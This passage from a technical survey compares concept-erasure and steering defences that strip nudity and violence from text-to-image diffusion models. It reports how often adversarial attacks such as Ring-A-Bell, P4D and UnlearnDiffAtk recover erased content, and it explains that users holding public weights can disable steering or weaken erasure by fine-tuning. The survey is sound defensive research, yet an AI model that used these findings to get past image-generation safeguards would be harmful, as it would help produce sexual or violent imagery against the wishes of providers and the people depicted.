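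These rates are probably too high because the researchers ran two versions of the test and reported the better result for each combination. When they fixed the settings in advance and repeated the test for cats erased with UCE, the direction worked in 7 of 48 pictures, or 15%, compared with 76% in the main results. The random direction never worked. The detector also passed some pictures that showed only fragments, such as cat fur without a cat.

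The result is also hard to interpret because the added direction comes from the original model. It may revive an ability that the erased model still has, or it may supply the missing content. Shi and colleagues found that adding the direction could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it, and they leave open how much the erased model retains. Repeating the test on a model that never learned the concept would help separate the two explanations.

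*No Concept Escapes the Audit* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports that erased concepts can still be recovered by bypassing the text and testing the denoising network directly. The paper's defence, AVCE, uses such tests to decide what to erase. With AVCE, attacks succeeded about a fifth as often as with the strongest competing defence.

### How far defences have improved

Three other defences from 2026 have published results for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps adjusting its erasure target during training so that the target represents a whole group of related words. PARSE, introduced in *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026), searches the text encoder's vocabulary for words that move the noise prediction in a similar direction to the target concept. It then removes those words' directions from the cross-attention values,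 except where they overlap with concepts to keep.

VisualErase, from Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, works from pictures. Its developers made clothed versions of 109 nude pictures. Training adds noise to a nude picture to get zₜ, and sets the target for the noise prediction to

target = (zₜ − √αₜ · z_clothed) / √(1 − αₜ)

where z_clothed is the latent of the clothed version. Subtracting this amount of noise from zₜ gives the clothed picture. VisualErase trains the model to predict this target both with the prompt and without one.

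All three papers used the same hostile-prompt attack, UnlearnDiffAtk. The table gives its success rate in percent and the change in FID from the original model on everyday captions.

| Method | Success, AEGIS paper | Success, PARSE paper | Success, VisualErase paper | FID change, AEGIS paper | FID change, PARSE paper | FID change, VisualErase paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 100 | 82.2 | 39.8 | – | – | – |
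| UCE | 79.6 | 70.9 | 7.7 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| ESD | 73.2 | 44.2 | 5.6 | +1.5 | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 64.8 | 5.4 | 0.7 | +2.6 | +1.6 | +1.4 |
| STEREO | 14.1 | 5.4 | 0.0 | +1.6 | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| SalUn | 11.3 | – | 0.0 | +16.9 | – | +17.1 |
| The paper's own method | 8.5 | 5.4 | 0.0 | +0.7 | 0.0 | +1.5 |

The rates differ so much between papers that they are useful only for comparisons within one column. Even the original model's rate ranges from 40% to 100%. AdvUnlearn does badly in the AEGIS paper, probably because that paper applied every method to the U-Net, whereas AdvUnlearn normally trains the text encoder.

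Within each paper, the newest methods resist this attack much better than ESD and UCE. They also degrade ordinary images less than SalUn, which roughly doubled the FID to achieve its low attack success rates, while the new methods raised it by at most 1.5 points. However, these figures come from the methods' developers, and each paper's own method has the lowest or joint-lowest attack success rate.

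Resistance to hostile text is also weak evidence of resistance to other inputs. Xiang and colleagues ran six attacks based on text or embeddings, and a text-free attack that works from an existing picture. Largely the same team had introduced the text-free attack in *TINA+* (2026). SalUn had a rate of 0% on all six text-based attacks, and STEREO's highest was 1.1%. On the text-free attack, both had a rate of 47.5%, and the other earlier methods ranged from 39% to 45%. The original model's rate was 42.4%, so erasure made hardly any difference against this attack.

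VisualErase reduced the text-free attack's success rate to 0%. A test on Van Gogh's style suggests why. The attack still succeeded 66% of the time after training only the prediction made with a prompt, but 2% of the time after training only the prediction made without one. Methods that work through the text may leave the prediction made without a prompt largely intact.

VisualErase sometimes replaces nudity with a blurred patch instead of clothes, which passes as safe but spoils the picture. None of the seven attacks retrains the model, so the 0% result doesn't show whether nudity would return after fine-tuning.

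*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) argues, with a mathematical proof, that robust erasure must harm related concepts because their representations overlap with the target's. FID on everyday captions would barely reflect this harm. Saha and colleagues report that PARSE preserves nearby concepts, and they show a tow truck that the model could still draw after PARSE erased "garbage truck". Such examples show that the harm can be small, but they don't refute the claim that some is unavoidable.

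### What a rate on ordinary prompts leaves open

In the VisualErase test, UCE's rate on ordinary nudity prompts was 0%, but its text-free rate was 41.5%. A low rate on ordinary prompts therefore doesn't prove that the concept is gone.

A high rate doesn't prove that a method can't erase the concept either, because the developer may have specified the target poorly. Li, Li and colleagues used ESD to erase the word "nudity" and measured how far the model's noise predictions moved. The predictions moved substantially for "nudity" and "naked" but much less for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure". On prompts that always produced nudity in the original model, the ESD model still produced it 20% of the time. Replacing ESD's fixed target with one that adapts during training lowered this to 6%. ESD's poor result with Chen and colleagues' list of 14 terms suggests the same problem.

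### Public weights and controlled systems

Steering isn't meant to remove a capability, so a steered model with a residual rate of zero could still draw everything the original can. This matters most when the weights are public, because users can then switch the steering off. They can't switch off erasure in the same way, but the developer can't control later fine-tuning, and even harmless fine-tuning can weaken the erasure, as fine-tuning on dog pictures did.

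A provider that runs the model on its own servers can argue that suppression is enough, because users can't remove the steering or retrain the model, and the provider can check finished pictures before releasing them. The evidence partly supports this. SLD's Max setting removed 96% of the unsafe pictures in Chen and colleagues' test with hostile prompts. In *M-ErasureBench*, learned embeddings brought back concepts erased by Receler 56% of the time for users with the weights, but 12.4% of the time for users without them.

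The reply is weaker for services that accept more than text. With inverted latents, the erased object still appeared in 79% of images from Receler and 95% from UCE. The users had the original public model but not the erased weights. A provider whose original model is private could withhold it, but a provider that lets users edit images or add their own embeddings still can't rely on tests with text prompts alone.

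## Results on newer image models

Most published removal rates come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model that researchers still rely on. Li and colleagues use this model by default in their 2026 paper introducing AEGIS, and their main tests cover only one harm, nudity.

Newer image models still produce nudity, some of them about as much as Stable Diffusion 1.4. On the I2P prompts, NudeNet detected 646 exposed body parts in pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4. *Z-Erase* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports 649 for Z-Image Turbo and 628 for HunyuanImage-3.0, two recent models with public weights. *EraseAnything++* (2026) reports 605 for FLUX.1 [dev], which has 12 billion parameters. The counts for SDXL (282) and SANA (91) are lower. Counts from different papers are only roughly comparable.

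### What changed inside the models

Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL have a U-Net with cross-attention layers. Most newer models have a transformer, which treats the image as a row of tokens, one for each small patch of the latent. Some transformers, including SANA, still have cross-attention. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 instead process text and image tokens with separate weights and let the two groups exchange information through self-attention. FLUX uses separate weights only in the first half of the network. Z-Image and HunyuanImage-3.0 have a single-stream design, which processes text and image tokens as one sequence with the same weights throughout.

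Newer models also have larger text encoders. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 combine CLIP with T5, a language model from Google. The version of T5 in FLUX represents each token with 4,096 numbers, compared with 768 for the CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

Many of these models also use flow matching. Training mixes a clean latent z₀ with pure noise z₁ along a straight line:

zₜ = (1 − t) · z₀ + t · z₁

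The network predicts the velocity z₁ − z₀ instead of the noise, and the sampler follows the predicted velocity back from noise to a picture. This change matters less for safety methods because velocities for different prompts can be added and subtracted just like noise predictions. Steering methods that combine predictions therefore need little adjustment.

### Why edits to cross-attention don't transfer

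UCE, MACE and ESD-x change cross-attention weights. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, only text passes through the key and value matrices that UCE edits. In a single-stream model, the keys are

K_image = H_image · W and K_text = H_text · W

where H stands for the tokens and W is the same matrix in both cases. Queries and values work the same way. An edit that changes the key for "nudity" therefore changes the keys for image patches as well. In the earlier two-number example, UCE's edit sent the embedding (1, 0) to (0, 1). In a single-stream model, it would do the same to any image patch at (1, 0), whatever the prompt was.

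Jiang and colleagues found that Z-Image produced noise when they fine-tuned its shared matrices directly, using ESD or EraseAnything (an erasure method for FLUX). They also tried finding the unwanted word in the prompt and setting its attention weights to zero. This removed the concept when the prompt spelled the word correctly, but the misspelling "Applee" still produced an apple.

FLUX's early layers have separate weights for text that erasure methods can modify, but researchers must first choose which layers to train. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) avoids this choice by modifying only the CLIP text encoder and then using it in FLUX. Nudity fell by nearly half, and the CLIP score on 1,000 COCO captions stayed the same. FLUX still receives the prompt through the unmodified T5 encoder, which may explain much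 of the remaining nudity.

### Z-Erase

Z-Erase, released in March 2026, makes erasure possible in single-stream models by changing how the shared matrices treat text and leaving their treatment of the image alone:

H′ = H · W + S · H · ΔW

ΔW is a LoRA correction, and S is a switch that equals 1 for text tokens and 0 for image tokens, so ΔW is added to the original W only for text tokens. The correction can still change the picture because image tokens take in information from the altered text tokens.

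Training uses ESD's target, with velocities in place of noise predictions, and also lowers the attention weights for the concept's words. A preservation loss penalizes changes to the model's predictions for unrelated concepts and for an empty prompt. Erasure and preservation often conflict, so Z-Erase adjusts the weight λ of the preservation loss L after every step:

λ ← λ − β · [(L_previous − L_now) / α + ε]

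The learning rate α is 0.001, the tolerance ε is 0.001 for nudity and violence, and β is 0.1. If the preservation loss rises by more than α · ε, or one millionth, in a single step, the bracket is negative and λ grows. Otherwise λ shrinks, which loosens the constraint on erasure. For example, if the loss rises by three millionths, the bracket is −0.003 + 0.001 = −0.002, and λ grows by 0.0002.

Jiang and colleagues tested Z-Erase on all 4,703 I2P prompts, erasing nudity and violence separately. They used NudeNet to count exposed body parts and Q16 to assess violence. The older methods in the table also needed Z-Erase's switch because they would have produced noise without it. They calculated FID and CLIP scores using 10,000 COCO captions.

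| Method on Z-Image Turbo | Nudity detections | FID | CLIP score | Violence detections | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 649 | 26.33 | 31.47 | 1,086 | 26.33 | 31.47 |
| Z-Erase | 161 | 26.46 | 31.25 | 324 | 27.62 | 31.17 |
| UCE | 157 | 38.38 | 21.66 | 561 | 36.02 | 27.02 |
| MACE | 199 | 28.75 | 30.48 | 382 | 29.63 | 29.86 |
| EraseAnything | 294 | 26.63 | 31.10 | – | – | – |
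| Concept ablation | 333 | 29.30 | 29.05 | 402 | 32.47 | 29.89 |
| ESD-u | 362 | 31.96 | 27.13 | 668 | 34.22 | 26.80 |
| ESD-x | 381 | 31.44 | 27.65 | 777 | 33.79 | 27.48 |

Z-Erase cut nudity detections by 75% and violence detections by 70%, with little damage to ordinary pictures. UCE left slightly fewer nudity detections but badly damaged the model. On HunyuanImage-3.0, Z-Erase cut nudity detections by 77%, from 628 to 145, while FID rose only from 23.1 to 23.6.

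The 1,086 violence detections probably include pictures that Q16 flagged for other reasons. If the researchers generated one picture per prompt, the share of pictures flagged fell from 23% to 7%.

Z-Erase's good image quality comes mostly from its preservation loss. Without that loss, nudity detections fell from 161 to 148, but FID worsened from 26.46 to 30.04.

Z-Erase was less effective against adversarial prompts. On 285 nudity prompts, it cut the share that produced nudity from 83% to 11% without an attack and from 93% to 25% under the Ring-A-Bell attack. The strongest attack still succeeded 43% of the time. EraseAnything had almost the same results under attack, so Z-Erase's advantage is mainly on ordinary prompts and in image quality.

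Thirty people also rated pictures from several methods and gave Z-Erase the best overall scores. But they judged erasure only for objects, artistic styles and abstract concepts such as "hug", so they didn't check the nudity and violence results.

Removing several kinds of harmful content at once may weaken the removal of each. Z-Erase trains a separate correction for each concept and averages them, so with seven concepts, each correction would have one-seventh of its strength. Jiang and colleagues show example images from this approach but don't report how often harmful content still appears.

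### CASteer on SDXL and SANA

With clipping, CASteer left overall inappropriate rates of 26.6% on SDXL and 30.5% on SANA, compared with 25.58% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows the percentage reduction for each model, calculated from the rates Gaintseva and colleagues report.

| Category | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | SDXL | SANA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 34% | 47% | 27% |
| Harassment | 32% | 34% | 29% |
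| Violence | 40% | 43% | 28% |
| Self-harm | 45% | 43% | 39% |
| Sexual | 66% | 29% | 39% |
| Shocking | 43% | 38% | 32% |
| Illegal activity | 56% | 35% | 40% |
| Overall | 48% | 37% | 34% |

The method also works on SDXL and SANA, but less well than on Stable Diffusion 1.4, mostly for sexual content and illegal activity. The models may not be the only reason, because the steering vectors changed from step to step only on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

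Clipped steering with the nudity vector alone barely worsened ordinary images. On COCO captions, SDXL's FID rose from 13.29 to 13.37 and its CLIP score fell from 31.53 to 31.45. SANA's FID rose from 22.65 to 23.51, and its CLIP score fell from 29.28 to 29.01. These scores don't cover the averaged vector.

The results on SANA show that CASteer works on transformers with cross-attention. Gaintseva and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested it on models without cross-attention, which include FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Z-Image.

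### Example pictures from FLUX

Kim and Ghadiyaram's sparse-autoencoder method acts on the text encoder, so it doesn't need cross-attention. For FLUX, they trained a new autoencoder with 65,536 features on the second-to-last layer of T5, again using I2P prompts. Their images show nudity disappearing as the steering gets stronger, but they don't report a rate for FLUX.

All the measured rates are for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The method cut the share of I2P prompts that produced nudity from 17.8% to 0.36%, while the FID on COCO captions rose from 16.71 to 18.67. Violence was much harder to remove, and on 750 hostile prompts the share of violent images fell from 99.6% to 43.7%. Even if the FLUX results for nudity are as good as the examples suggest, they are little evidence that the method would remove violence.

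*PEAK* (2026), which also uses sparse autoencoders, likewise illustrates its results on SDXL and FLUX with pictures. It does the same for its test on violence, where the chosen features responded to blood and injuries. A few successful examples can show that a method works on a new model, but not how often it fails.

### Steering Fields

In *Steering Fields*, Facchiano, Lenssen and colleagues (September 2026) report measured rates for FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5. Their method steers the velocity and recalculates the steering direction at every step. They argue that a fixed steering vector can't suit both the noisy start of generation and the detailed end.

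At each step, the model predicts three velocities: v_src for the user's prompt, v_away for the unwanted concept and v_tar for a replacement. For nudity, v_away comes from the average embedding of 50 prompts such as "a nude model standing in a studio", and v_tar from 50 matching prompts with clothed people. The method then looks for the velocity v that minimizes

‖v − v_src‖² + μ‖v − v_tar‖² − λ‖v − v_away‖²

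The first term keeps v close to the user's request, the second pulls it towards the replacement, and the third pushes it away from the unwanted concept. Setting the derivative to zero gives

v = (v_src + μ · v_tar − λ · v_away) / (1 + μ − λ)

On FLUX, μ and λ are both 0.3, so the denominator is 1 and the formula becomes

v = v_src + 0.3 · (v_tar − v_away)

If the predictions for one cell are 0.30 for the prompt, 0.10 for clothed people and 0.35 for nude people, the steered velocity is 0.30 + 0.3 × (0.10 − 0.35) = 0.225. Stable Diffusion 3.5 is steered the same way, with both settings at 0.4.

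Steering Fields closely resembles SLD, which also recalculates its steering direction at every step. Its main additions are the replacement concept and the use of flow models. Unlike SLD, it has no threshold, so it steers the whole picture. It also needs three predictions per step, while the unsteered model needs one.

Facchiano and colleagues used adversarial prompts, 79 from Ring-A-Bell and 151 from P4D, with 64 random seeds. The table gives the percentage of images in which NudeNet detected nudity. For comparison, the last two rows give Kim and Ghadiyaram's results for the same older methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

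| Model and prompts | No removal | UCE | ESD | EraseAnything | SAFREE | Steering Fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX, Ring-A-Bell | 70.7 | 72.3 | 41.9 | 63.0 | – | 37.3 |
| FLUX, P4D | 55.7 | 56.1 | 31.0 | 38.9 | – | 24.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, Ring-A-Bell | 47.3 | – | – | – | 36.1 | 29.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, P4D | 44.3 | – | – | – | 33.3 | 23.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, Ring-A-Bell | 88.1 | 10.9 | 28.4 | – | 46.3 | – |
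| Stable Diffusion 1.4, P4D | 98.7 | 29.9 | 9.3 | – | 40.8 | – |

Steering Fields has the lowest nudity rate in every test on the newer models, but it still leaves nudity in roughly a quarter to a third of the pictures. Its rate on FLUX is only about five to seven percentage points lower than ESD's.

The older methods do much worse on the newer models. UCE removed most of the nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 but none from FLUX. On the P4D prompts, ESD removed 91% of the nudity with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 44% with FLUX. The two papers used different selections of Ring-A-Bell prompts and may have set NudeNet differently, but these differences are unlikely to explain why UCE removed none of the nudity from FLUX. UCE's default settings may not suit FLUX.

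The P4D prompts come from attacks on ESD and SLD. Prompts optimized against FLUX with Steering Fields might succeed more often.

Facchiano and colleagues also asked a vision-language model whether each picture showed nudity. On Ring-A-Bell, steering lowered the model's average probability of "yes" from 0.79 to 0.52 with FLUX and from 0.78 to 0.59 with Stable Diffusion 3.5. These drops are proportionally smaller than those measured with NudeNet, perhaps because some pictures remained suggestive after steering removed the exposed body parts. The researchers acknowledge that prompts about intimacy without explicit nudity are harder to steer.

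On 1,000 COCO captions, steering left the CLIP score unchanged for both models. The FID, measured against the unsteered model's own pictures, was 34.16 for FLUX and 46.38 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Steering therefore changed ordinary pictures, but these values don't measure whether it made them less realistic.

A comparison with fixed steering vectors on FLUX supports recalculating the direction. The best fixed vector left nudity in 41.8% of the Ring-A-Bell pictures, compared with 37.3% for the recalculated direction, and changed ordinary pictures more. However, the fixed vector's result came from the highest strength the researchers list, and its nudity rate was still falling as strength increased. A stronger fixed vector might have done as well, though it would probably have reduced quality further.

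### Violence and the untested harms

Facchiano and colleagues tested violence removal only on FLUX. They steered from the prompt "violent, explosion, blood, weapons, war" towards the prompt "happy, peaceful, calm", because single prompts worked better than averages of 50. The violence score fell from 0.80 to 0.55 on one set of violent prompts and from 0.65 to 0.34 on another. These scores probably come from the vision-language model, because NudeNet can't detect violence.

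Removing violence changed ordinary pictures more than removing nudity did. The CLIP score fell from 0.31 to 0.28, and the FID was 48.77. EraseAnything had slightly worse violence scores (0.61 and 0.37) but changed ordinary pictures less, with an FID of 34.92.

Neither Z-Erase nor Steering Fields reports rates for hate, harassment, self-harm, shocking content or illegal activity. Conditioned Activation Transport covers a wider range of harms on Z-Image, but its main result is a single rate for all of them combined. CASteer's results across seven categories suggest that how well a method removes nudity is a poor guide to how well it removes other inappropriate content. On SANA, clipped steering reduced nudity detections by 98% but the rate for hate prompts by only 27%.

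Z-Erase, Steering Fields and CASteer also come from researchers who work separately from the image models' developers. The papers' residual rates therefore measure what an added method can achieve, while the "no removal" rates are for the weights that users can download. Those weights can still produce nudity, whatever the developers of FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Z-Image did to limit it.
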